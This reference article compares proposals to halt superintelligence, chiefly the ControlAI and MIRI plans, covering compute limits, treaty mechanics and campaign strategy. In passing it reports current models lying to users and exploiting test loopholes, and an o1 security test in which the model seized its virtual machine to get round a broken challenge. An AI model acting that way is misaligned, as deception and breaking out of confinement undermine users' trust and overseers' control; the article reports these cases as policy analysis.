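# How plans to halt superintelligence expect national measures to bring other states into a treaty

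## The plans and what they ask countries to do first

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several AI companies have made it their stated goal. Since 2024 a small number of research and campaign groups have responded by publishing halt plans, which are proposals to stop the development of superintelligence, usually while allowing safer, narrower AI. The most detailed come from ControlAI, a London-based nonprofit that lobbies legislators, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. Both organisations' plans start with steps that countries can take now and finish with a treaty that nearly every state has joined, but they agree much more on the treaty than on how to reach it.

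### Why the authors want a halt

Developers make a large AI model by running an automated training process, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The process adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs score well, and the result is largely opaque even to the developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's main report on the subject, argue that nobody can therefore give a system a particular goal by hand. They point to current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tests despite their developers' efforts. Such faults are mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but a system that outthinks its overseers and acts on its own might be impossible to correct. On this argument, it could kill everyone, either on purpose or as a side effect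 of pursuing something else.

Nobody can measure how likely that is. The evidence is mostly expert opinion, and experts disagree. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI can outperform humans at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. The MIRI authors reply that even 10% is intolerable, since governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They add that people who doubt the risk of extinction may want a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment and geopolitical instability.

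One country cannot halt the development of superintelligence alone, because a ban in one place leaves developers everywhere else free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped, with no enforcement elsewhere, the halt might last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. These rough figures come from 2025 comparisons of existing models, and they acknowledge that they do not know how far that year's most advanced models were from superintelligence. However, the reasoning does not depend much on the exact numbers.

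### What inspectors can count

Nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, so most halt plans regulate compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to train a model. Developers train and run AI on specialised processors called AI chips, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit for comparing them. One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision MIRI uses for counting, and sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.

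Frontier developers need thousands of these chips, few companies make them, and a large data centre is visible from space. The plans therefore present verification, the methods states use to check that others keep to an agreement, as feasible. In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, ControlAI's founder compares compute to uranium, though he also calls it only a proxy for what a system can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats whether states would accept the monitoring as a key issue for any such agreement.

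### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A treaty goes through several steps before it binds anyone. A government that signs it usually signals that it intends to join, and takes on little more than a duty not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. The state then ratifies the treaty by confirming its consent under its own constitutional rules. In the United States, the president can do this only after two thirds of the senators present have agreed. The treaty enters into force once its own conditions are met, often a set number of ratifications or ratification by certain named states. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which cut their long-range nuclear arsenals, in 1991, but it entered into force only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

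Accession, in the broad sense, means that a state formally joins a treaty, whether as a founder or later. States that have joined are parties, and all others are non-parties.

These distinctions matter more for AI than they might for warheads. MIRI's draft gives parties 120 days from entry into force to find and register their large chip clusters. A delay as long as START's would let developers keep training larger models for three years, and the draft would allow those models to remain in use afterwards. National measures could restrain developers in the meantime, at least in the countries that adopt them.

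### The plans

Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published A Narrow Path in October 2024. The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international bodies so that rivalry between states does not undermine those controls. Phase 2, "Flourishing", covers the research needed to build powerful AI that humans can control.

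Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the authors set a figure of 20 years so that they would have to check whether their measures, taken together, would hold for that long. He also thinks governments need about that much time to build institutions and a science of intelligence. For Phase 1 he describes an international commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and a joint laboratory called GUARD. The laboratory would do research too risky for private companies and share the results, once proven safe, with the countries that had signed. Sharing the results is meant to make membership valuable, and those who broke the rules would face sanctions.

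ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* (2025) sets out how to get such measures passed. The first step is to design policies against ASI and its precursors. The second is to inform everyone who matters in the democratic process, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and persuade them to take a stance. ControlAI has drafted bills for the United Kingdom and the United States, and in *How to Help* it aims to promote the same policies in as many countries as possible. Under the plan, individual nations lead by legislating at home and then build "enough consensus and pressure for an international treaty". The plan does not explain how consensus among the countries that have legislated becomes pressure on those that have not. The treaty has since become the campaign's focus. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has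 an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

MIRI's staff wrote a model treaty first and then asked what could lead up to it. One version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The fuller version is the report that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. In it, the United States and China, the leading states in AI, head a coalition of states that have adopted the halt and act together to bring in or restrain the rest. The two countries are the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either can block a decision.

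The MIRI authors expect these two governments to bring in nearly every other country by using their influence, offering security and access to permitted AI infrastructure, and, if necessary, imposing economic sanctions. They concede that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report, from May, still presents the plan as one example of an agreement. Another *Summary* (2026), of MIRI's paper on AI governance and extinction, ranks an "off switch and halt" as the best way to prevent loss of control and contrasts it with a US national project that would race for a decisive advantage.

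In their paper on how middle powers could prevent superintelligence, Alex Amadori and colleagues propose that these countries form a coalition first, without waiting for the United States or China, and use their combined weight to bring in other states. Middle powers are states with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI programme, such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

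Three other proposals are similar. *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls for hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. He would enforce the caps through law and security features built into the chips. In the appendices, an international agency would agree on limits with the signatories, and the limits would then take legal force in those countries. The agency could lower them as algorithms improve, or raise them if safety guarantees become good enough.

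*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) criticizes many existing initiatives for relying on voluntary commitments or loosely defined principles. Its conditional treaty is milder than MIRI's. Development above a compute threshold would need strict oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks proved unacceptable.

Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, aims more to delay superintelligence than to halt it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence permanently but can delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

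The table compares the five plans that differ most on the order of moves.

| Plan | Who moves first | What they do at home | How other states are meant to come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Narrow Path | Any country, at once | Ban superintelligence and its precursors, license advanced AI, cap compute | International oversight, shared benefits from a joint laboratory, sanctions for violators |
| Direct Institutional Plan (ControlAI) | Any country whose legislators ControlAI or its allies can persuade | Pass the same kind of bans and licensing rules | Growing consensus and pressure for a treaty |
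| MIRI's agreement (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China | Track chips, assess models and prepare verification; bans follow with the agreement | The two leaders' influence, access to permitted AI, sanctions if needed |
| Middle-powers plan (Amadori and colleagues) | Middle powers | Adopt the halt themselves | The coalition's combined economic and diplomatic weight |
| *Keep the Future Human* | National governments, with the makers of AI chips as the point of control | Cap compute for training and running AI | Agreements based on self-interest and common interest |

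### The first-phase measures

First-phase measures are the laws and institutions that a plan asks a country to adopt at home before a treaty is in force. ControlAI lists four that it says any government can adopt immediately:

- a ban on the deliberate development of superintelligence;
- a prohibition on dangerous capabilities and precursors of superintelligence, such as automated AI research and hacking;
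- a duty on companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities;
- a licensing system for advanced AI development.

The ban is the easiest measure to write and probably the hardest to apply. "Deliberate" depends on intent, and a company can always describe its next model as something less than superintelligence. ControlAI defines ASI as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, which an inspector could not test. Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty in their treaty text, which defines ASI as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They address it by presuming that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt at superintelligence, whatever the developer calls it. A national ban would need a similar rule.

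The rule on precursors is meant to protect the other rules. Miotti argues on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that if AI systems can improve other AI systems, they can soon outgrow any limit a regulator has set, and so can a system that can break out of the computer environment in which its developer confined it. He cites a mild early case from a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The challenge was broken and o1 could not solve it as set, so it gained control of the surrounding virtual machine and started a new environment in which it could.

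To limit AI self-improvement, A Narrow Path would prohibit "found systems" from improving other found systems. Found systems are models produced by mathematical optimisation rather than designed piece by piece by a human. Humans could still improve AI, and handwritten code could still optimise other handwritten code. Miotti says it would be a clear violation if GPT-4 gave considerable help with the development of GPT-5. He would allow a tool that transcribes the developers' meetings, as well as the use of AI to design chips, and would leave the cases in between to the courts.

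Many cases fall in between. Miotti acknowledged in the same interview that Anthropic and OpenAI already used their current models to speed up work on the next ones, and by late 2025 Scher and colleagues cited large technology companies that said AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. A country that passed this measure now would have to undo a common working practice, which is much harder than forbidding something nobody does yet.

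Under the duty to prove safety in advance, Miotti wants AI developers to show what a system cannot do, much as a bridge builder must calculate what load a bridge will bear before anyone drives across it. This is manageable for narrow systems. The developer of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, can say with some confidence that it will not hack a bank. Miotti thinks such proof is possible in principle for general systems but says that nobody has produced it. A developer might show, for example, that a model had learned nothing about chemistry and so could not help with chemical weapons. Until somebody finds a method that works more broadly, strict enforcement would keep the most capable general models switched off, so this duty may be the most restrictive item on the list even though it resembles routine product regulation.

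Licensing ties the other three together. In Miotti's account, the regime uses both a compute threshold and a performance test. An AI that outperforms human remote workers at their own tasks would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little compute went into it. The regime would therefore still cover a developer who needed less compute because of a better algorithm. *A Narrow Path* would also cap the total computing power of each data centre, so that anyone who broke the rules would still need years to assemble enough chips for a much larger model. These measures all require a competent regulator. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of the plan, identifies national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" as a pillar of the design, and doubts that regulators in China would have that independence.

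In MIRI's plan, by contrast, Scher and colleagues advise governments to find out now where AI chips are, study how smugglers move them, fund research on verification, and set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. Domestically, they want AI companies to share information confidentially with key officials and a US government team to assess new models. These steps do not include a ban on large training runs. In the path they sketch, Washington and Beijing first issue a joint declaration, then make confidential yearly disclosures and give advance notice of major training runs, and negotiate the prohibitions only in the third stage. Scher and colleagues call this scenario hypothetical and stop short of recommending it.

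"National measures first" covers two different requests. ControlAI wants a country to accept the restriction before others do, with the sacrifices that involves. MIRI's preparatory steps require little sacrifice and commit a government to almost nothing, so they are easier to adopt but a weaker signal to others.

### MIRI's training limits

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the most specific about what a halt would forbid. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Developers would need no permission below 10²² FLOP. The version on the book's website sets the same upper and lower limits in its *Article IV*. Both drafts allow for exceptions under oversight, and the report names self-driving vehicles and medical technology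 as possible exceptions.

A stricter cap, 10²³ FLOP, applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model. The draft counts all new training of any model that predates the treaty as post-training. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had publicly released the weights of many of them. Nobody can take back the released weights, but a treaty can still forbid people from making those models much more capable.

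The upper limit is below the compute used to train leading models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August of that year, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what the draft would allow. The paper explains that the limit is low because nobody can predict which scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and because algorithms keep improving. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in two years would match one nine times as large today. That is why the plan also restricts AI research, which the paper itself describes as controversial.

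They also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This threshold only partly fits their limits on training. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, as the report notes. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slow enough to discourage most cheats. But they would reach 10²³ FLOP in only about ten weeks, or perhaps five months at a more realistic half speed. A group with half a million dollars of unmonitored chips could therefore exceed the post-training limit on an existing model within a year. Scher and colleagues describe all their thresholds as best guesses that need further study, and the 16-H100 threshold looks like the first to revisit.

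## How a national law is supposed to lead to a treaty

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre treats most prohibited AI development as a matter for international agreement, since a developer can generally get round a local ban by moving. A plan that begins with national laws therefore has to explain how the laws of a few states change what the others do. No plan gives the whole explanation in one place, but the pieces fit into a chain of six links:

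1. A first country passes a ban.
2. The ban lasts.
3. Other countries follow.
4. Together, these countries have enough leverage to move the rest.
5. The United States and China accept.
6. A treaty with verification takes effect before anyone builds superintelligence.

### Which plan relies on which link

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan explicitly has nations legislate at home before any treaty exists. The other two main plans don't include this step. The measures that Scher and colleagues recommend for today don't include a ban. In the middle-powers plan, the agreement takes effect only once its signatories make up at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so no country has to go first on its own.

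The second link gets little attention. A Narrow Path aims for measures that hold for 20 years, or four to five parliamentary terms in most democracies, but the Direct Institutional Plan has no provision against repeal. A later majority can repeal an ordinary statute, and AI companies would have a continuing incentive to encourage that. MIRI's draft gives the treaty more protection than a national law would have. Article XV requires a party that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision.

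ControlAI asserts the third link but hardly explains it. Its outline of the plan says that every country that commits to act makes a global restriction more likely. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* attributes this to momentum, because victories are public and so each one makes the next easier. This could mean only that each law leaves one fewer country to persuade. That is true, but 150 bans in countries without a frontier developer would leave frontier development unaffected. The more interesting claim is that one country's law makes another country's law more likely, which needs evidence from how governments behave. ControlAI's own experience is mostly of lawmakers following other lawmakers rather than parliaments following other parliaments.

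ControlAI is vague about leverage, the fourth link. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, a fundraising post for the organisation, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour expect a ban to come from a "sufficiently motivated, sufficiently powerful initial coalition" but do not say how much power is sufficient. They would give priority to the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, because it contains the most powerful countries that they are confident of influencing by democratic means. The middle-powers plan is more specific and sets a population threshold. The G7 without the United States holds only about one in twenty of the world's people, so meeting that threshold would require large developing countries as well.

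Every plan that ends in a universal treaty needs the fifth link. MIRI's plan begins with it. Miotti and colleagues hope the leading states will decide that joining serves their national interests. If China or others stay out, they say, the coalition must be powerful enough to deter them from building superintelligence. The middle-powers plan relies on rivalry between the leading states. Either could badly weaken the other by joining the coalition, so each has a reason not to be left outside.

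MIRI has done the most work on the final link, at least on how verification would operate. Finishing a treaty in time is harder. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that START took nine years of intermittent negotiation and three more to enter into force. At that pace, a treaty whose negotiation began in 2026 would enter into force in 2038. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research run from 2028 to 2033. A treaty would have to move much faster than START did, and in ControlAI's sequence several national campaigns have to succeed before negotiation begins.

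### Three orders of moves

ControlAI starts at the national level because of how it thinks governments make decisions. Miotti and colleagues argue that the executive branch, which conducts negotiations, seldom takes a bold position and pursues it on its own. Officials respond to colleagues, news, legislators and voters. A ban means giving up economic and military advantages, and a government will accept that loss only if it feels pressure from many directions at once. Campaigners have to create that pressure separately in each country. The approach is also practical because a campaign group can start in any parliament whose members will meet with it, without waiting for a foreign partner.

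The fundraising post, however, gives national law a smaller role than the Direct Institutional Plan does. It describes the task as getting each country motivated to seek an international prohibition. Its hoped-for steps in the United States are public statements, hearings in Congress and moves towards negotiation, but not an American ban. The group behind the post would still press for bills in the United Kingdom, but the national bills described in its policy work would carry out a country's obligations under an international agreement. In that version, a government first has to want a treaty, and the law follows the treaty.

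In an essay on countries that stay outside an agreement, MIRI calls a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place will catch up and then continue as before. MIRI therefore wants both leading countries to join an agreement early, along with places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control essential steps in chipmaking.

Cost is another reason to begin with large states. Monitoring countries that have not joined is most expensive at the start, when there are many of them and few parties to share the work. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate because the expense is large relative to their economies and they have smaller intelligence services to build on. If the United States and China set up the monitoring first, a small state could join a system that already runs. In the staged path that Scher and colleagues sketch, the two countries'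 disclosures to each other become a standard format that other governments can then use for their own reports.

This sequence skips many of the steps from a national law to a treaty, but it starts with the hardest one. Scher and colleagues believe leaders would find the will to act if they understood the risk, which leaves open who would convince them and how.

The middle-powers plan responds to that problem by starting without either leading state. A middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a companion paper, argues that such states have reason to hurry, because once AI does most AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements and the leader's advantage can only grow. Everyone else then has less and less to bargain with. The 20% thresholds let a government sign early and show that it is willing,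 without giving up much while the coalition is still weak.

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls this an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". The thresholds answer part of his objection, since a signatory risks little until the agreement takes effect. After that, the objection seems to apply to states that join later as much as to founders. The United States could offer any single member a good deal to leave, and that member would still benefit from whatever safety the others had achieved.

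### Why ControlAI opposes a ban on data centres

ControlAI supports a domestic ban on superintelligence but opposes a proposal in American politics to ban the construction of new data centres. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, argue on ControlAI's behalf that a construction ban would not stop superintelligence. Companies could use existing data centres, build new ones in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, or invest in better algorithms. By the essay's figures, training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may originally have cost about $43,000, and training an equivalent now costs about $73.

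The United States would lose computing power and current AI systems that armies, laboratories and ordinary businesses depend on. Leahy and Alfour regard giving these up alone as "unilateral disarmament", since the country would be trusting China to follow with no reason to expect that it would.

They think it is good for countries to ban superintelligence itself unilaterally, because it threatens the country that builds it as much as any other. They would restrict its precursors, defined as all the tools, techniques and resources critical to its development, through international agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of states has joined.

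The distinction holds for finished superintelligence. If nobody can control it, a country loses nothing by renouncing it, whatever its rivals do. But a law has to stop developers before they finish, while they are still working on precursors. ControlAI's first-phase measures prohibit some precursors, including AI hacking. Leahy and Alfour cite an AI model's skill at finding flaws in computer systems as evidence that precursors have strategic value. By their argument, the American government would be disarming if it banned such systems while other countries did not.

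Relocation is a problem for both bans too, because a company that can move a data centre abroad can also move a superintelligence project. Leahy and Alfour accept that no plan works if it leaves adversaries free to build ASI. A narrow domestic ban stops little and demands little of the country that passes it, so it gives other governments no evidence of a sacrifice. A broad ban might slow developers down, but it would require the same sacrifice that leads ControlAI to reject the data-centre ban.

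The distinction works better for a middle power. The United Kingdom and Canada have no leading AI programme to give up, so they would lose far less from even a broad ban than the United States would. That could explain why ControlAI asks the United Kingdom for licensing and precursor rules but warns the United States against ruling out data centres. But ControlAI has also drafted a bill for the United States, and Leahy and Alfour do not say which precursors, if any, the United States should restrict before other countries do.

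A legislature could avoid the dilemma by passing a law that takes effect only when certain other states have passed the same one. This would fit the conditional agreements that Leahy and Alfour recommend. Until then, though, domestic developers could continue as before.

### When a state would join

The plans rely on persuasion, example, demonstration, market power and coercion to bring states in. To compare these mechanisms, it helps to write down what a government weighs. The inequality below, the joining condition, is this reference's own and appears in none of the plans. A state joins when

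R + A + S > G + C

where the terms are as the government itself sees them:

- R is the reduction in risk to the state that comes from joining;
- A is the value of benefits reserved for members;
- S is the cost of staying outside;
- G is what the state expects to gain by continuing to develop AI beyond the limits;
- C is the cost of complying, including inspections and lost business.

| Mechanism | What it does | Terms it changes |
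|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Convinces a government that superintelligence endangers it | Raises R; lowers G if the government also concludes that nobody could control the result |
| Example | Shows that another country has accepted the limits | Raises R if this makes the danger more credible or a joint halt more likely |
| Demonstration | Shows that inspectors can enforce a ban at a bearable cost | Lowers C; raises R because the halt is more likely to hold |
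| Market power | Reserves chips, computing services and customers for members | Raises A and S; lowers G |
| Coercion | Punishes or disrupts development outside the treaty | Raises S; lowers G |

R counts only the difference that a state's own membership makes to its safety. For a small country with few chips and no frontier developer, this may be close to zero, because most of the danger to it comes from AI developed in other countries. If the leading states halt, the small country is safer whether or not it has joined, and if they continue, joining does not protect it. For either leading state, R can be large, but only if the other one also stops.

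Two invented cases show how the terms work together. The numbers have no unit, and only their relative sizes matter. In the first case, a country that imports its AI chips has R at 2, A at 1, S at 0, G at 4 and C at 1. The terms in favour of joining (R, A and S) total 3 and the terms against (G and C) total 5, so the country stays out. In the second case, the coalition refuses to supply chips to non-parties. This raises S to 2, because staying out now hurts the country, and lowers G to 2, because a programme without chips is less promising. The totals are now 5 in favour and 3 against, so the country joins, although it is no more worried about superintelligence than before.

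A leading state might have R at 2, A at 0.5, S at 0.5, G at 6 and C at 1. It has chips and a large market of its own, so other countries have little to offer it or withhold from it. The terms in favor of joining total 3, and the terms against total 7. If nothing else changes, the state joins only when R rises above 6, three times its starting value. Pressure alone would have to raise S above 4.5, nine times its starting value. Persuasion could both raise R and lower G, because a government that came to doubt that anyone could control superintelligence would also expect to gain less from the race. With R at 4, the state would join once G fell below 4.

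These numbers can show which kind of pressure suits which kind of state, but they don't measure any real government's views. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the leading states' choice more formally, with a model in which two rival states each decide whether to race or pause, and a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build it. In the joining condition, a worse catastrophe raises R and a bigger prize for winning raises G. The model has no counterpart to A or S.

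The 15% figure allows a rough calculation, much simpler than the full model. It assumes that a state is sure to win if it races and avoids catastrophe, and gets nothing if it pauses. If a safe victory is worth 1, racing is worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the badness of catastrophe. Pausing is then the better choice if catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. A government that took extinction seriously might well judge it to be that bad. If the government put the risk at 1%, catastrophe would have to be more than 99 times as bad as victory is good for pausing to be the better choice.

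Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds. In "Safe Harmony", both states fear catastrophe enough to pause. In "Trust", each prefers a joint pause to a joint race but is afraid of pausing while the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also treats the race as a trust dilemma. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Verification and a simultaneous start could solve a trust dilemma, which is a good argument for MIRI's sequence.

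The other two worlds are worse for the plans. In "Preemption", both states race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. If the gap between the United States and China is close to the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate, the two countries are fairly near that point. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In that world, a national ban could make sense for the country that passes it and still make its rival less likely to follow.

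Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and Aguirre, who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, is one of its seven authors. The 15% is their own reading of expert surveys, which vary widely. They also argue that governments are moving towards a pause because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which show only indirectly what decision-makers in Washington and Beijing believe.

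### How a ban can push other states away

When a country adopts a halt, some of the effects abroad make other states less willing to join. The first effect MIRI lists is that the runner-up catches up. This matters mainly when a leading state stops. A ban in Canada would not give another country the lead, because Canada is not ahead.

Researchers can relocate after any ban. Scher and colleagues put the number of people with the skills to advance frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands, and MIRI warns that even a few of them could make a large difference to a programme in a non-party state. Leahy and Alfour note that a co-founder of OpenAI set up a new company in Israel, and that employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have gone to work in China. These people moved without a ban, so their cases show that researchers can move easily but not how many would leave because of a law.

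Firms in non-party states can also undercut regulated competitors, because they do not pay for inspections and licences. Firms in countries that are still deciding whether to join will therefore lobby their governments against it. Firms that hope to profit from working close to the edge of superintelligence will lobby too, and MIRI points out that they would not have to pay for the damage if superintelligence killed everyone. More responsible companies may then oppose the treaty as well, because they do not want to compete with such rivals. In the joining condition, undercutting raises C for states that have not yet joined, and an inflow of researchers raises G for the states that receive them.

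MIRI proposes remedies for most of these problems. Treaty parties would ban imports of AI services from non-parties and share computing power for permitted uses among themselves. They would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research anywhere in the world, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. These remedies only work for a coalition with many customers and most of the world's chips. A single middle power that banned foreign AI services would mainly hurt its own businesses.

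This complicates ControlAI's sequence, because the first country to legislate faces relocation and undercutting immediately, but the means of dealing with them arrive only at the fourth link, when the coalition has become powerful. A small first mover may lose little because it has few frontier researchers and companies. MIRI does not estimate how large these effects are, so it is hard to say whether they would outweigh the encouragement that a first law gives other countries.

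### The odds of the whole chain

If each of the six links in the chain has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is about 53%. It falls to about 12% if each link has a 70% chance, and to about 1.6% at 50%. Small disagreements about individual links therefore lead to large disagreements about the plan's chance of success.

This arithmetic is sound only if each figure is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones have held. The links clearly affect one another. A serious accident, for example, could alarm many governments at once and make every link more likely to hold. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such alarm, and each link has a 90% chance of holding if it happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Each link then has a 48% chance overall, and multiplying six of those gives about 1%. But the true chance that all six hold is about 16%, nearly all of it from the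 case in which governments are alarmed. Anyone who multiplies six separately estimated probabilities could therefore be far too pessimistic.

Success at the fourth link could also reduce the chances of the fifth, if Leicht is right that open attempts to constrain the United States from outside have made Americans more hostile to international governance of AI. Every year spent on the early links also leaves less time for the treaty. But a treaty could come about by another route, such as a direct deal between Washington and Beijing, so its odds could be higher than the odds of this chain succeeding.

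ControlAI has published its own estimate. Miotti and colleagues put the chance of achieving an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. For six equally likely links, that would mean a chance of about 68% each with the smaller budget and 82% with the larger one. A footnote explains that they produced the probabilities "mostly by gut feeling" after considering six barriers:

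- ControlAI must keep a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
- Its estimates of what money can buy, such as advertising views per dollar, must hold.
- The approach must work at the larger scale, and the funding must continue if a treaty takes more than a year.
- Superintelligence must become one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
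- The governments that champion a ban must act on a correct understanding of the danger.
- The major powers must join and enforce the ban, or the coalition must be strong enough to deter those that stay out.

Some readers objected that nothing in this list explains why the larger budget gives a 30% chance rather than 3% or 0.3%, and that ControlAI had no forecasting record to support such a figure. The organisation replied that two people who had written the plan guessed separately and reached similar numbers. One of them had begun to multiply conditional probabilities but stopped because adding steps always lowers the result. That is a fair concern about the method, but two people who wrote the same plan are likely to share blind spots, so their agreement adds little support. The figures also appear in a request for money.

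The list also describes ControlAI's campaign in much more detail than the diplomacy. Its first three barriers concern the organisation, and the next two concern public attention and how governments respond to it. The last barrier includes winning over the leading states, building enough leverage to deter any that refuse, and enforcing the result. If each of the first five had an 80% chance of being overcome, the last would need a chance of about 30% for the overall chance to be 10%. ControlAI's record so far is mainly briefings and public support from lawmakers, which is little evidence of whether 30% is right.

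## Convincing other governments that superintelligence endangers them

Plans to halt superintelligence depend on persuasion more than on any other mechanism. A government that believes superintelligence would kill its own citizens has a selfish reason to stop developing it and to want every other state to stop too.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI argues that nations would not reject a ban "if they understand the threat." North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, which MIRI attributes to its leaders knowing that nobody wins a nuclear war. MIRI thinks people who expect some state to defy a ban are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. It accepts that a reckless government might take that bet, and that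 some governments may believe those are the odds, but it argues that the odds are wrong because no one is close to being able to control a superintelligence.

The North Korean example supports only part of this argument. It suggests that even a very hostile government avoids destroying itself. But North Korea built the bomb, at great cost and against heavy pressure, because it expected to control the weapon. Building superintelligence is itself the danger, so a government that expected to keep control could make the same choice with a much worse result.

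The argument also works only on leaders who accept its premise. The book's website leaves open whether they will, and MIRI's model agreement assumes that at least some world leaders are already quite worried. Leaders must first be convinced that there is a danger, which ControlAI has set out to do.

### ControlAI's method

Miotti and colleagues believe that politicians are unconcerned mainly because nobody has explained the problem to them plainly. ControlAI's staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times. Most of those lawmakers had never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction, and didn't know of the Center for AI Safety's statement, in which leading scientists and the heads of the top AI companies called reducing that risk a global priority. Miotti and colleagues blame experts who admit their fears at private parties but speak vaguely in public. They expect to meet less resistance than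 most political campaigns do, since extinction would kill everyone, whatever their party, class or country.

The campaigners also want lawmakers to worry specifically about extinction. Because a ban requires large sacrifices, they expect a politician who merely dislikes AI to settle for a weaker measure. Their campaign therefore leaves out all other AI risks.

Its procedure borrows from sales, where a company counts how many prospects get through each stage and then tries to improve the rate:

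1. Staff contact every lawmaker in a parliament, without relying on introductions.
2. They brief those who agree to meet on superintelligence, the risk of extinction and the case for an international ban.
3. At the end of the meeting they ask the lawmaker to support a short campaign statement publicly.
4. They encourage supporters to speak or write about the danger themselves. ControlAI counts a declaration only if it explicitly mentions extinction or preventing superintelligence, and only if it follows a briefing.
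5. They work with supporters on debates, hearings and amendments.
6. In the next country, they cite the lawmakers who have already signed.

The last step, using support in one parliament to win support in the next, is the part of ControlAI's campaign that comes closest to working across borders. ControlAI started with no supporters in Britain, but in Canada, Germany and the United States its staff could say from the outset that dozens of British lawmakers from several parties recognised the threat. ControlAI claims only that this makes the next parliament slightly easier to persuade.

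All the headline figures come from ControlAI's own count. ControlAI published them in its *2025 Impact report*, in a March update by Andrea Miotti (2026) and in the fundraising post by Miotti and colleagues. It also supplied figures for a review of the British campaign by lgonza and a co-author, both from the volunteer network Torchbearer Community.

| Date | What ControlAI counted | Published by |
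|---|---|---|
| To January 2026 | Over 200 parliamentarians briefed; over 110 British supporters | ControlAI |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers briefed, plus contact with over 90 US congressional offices | Miotti |
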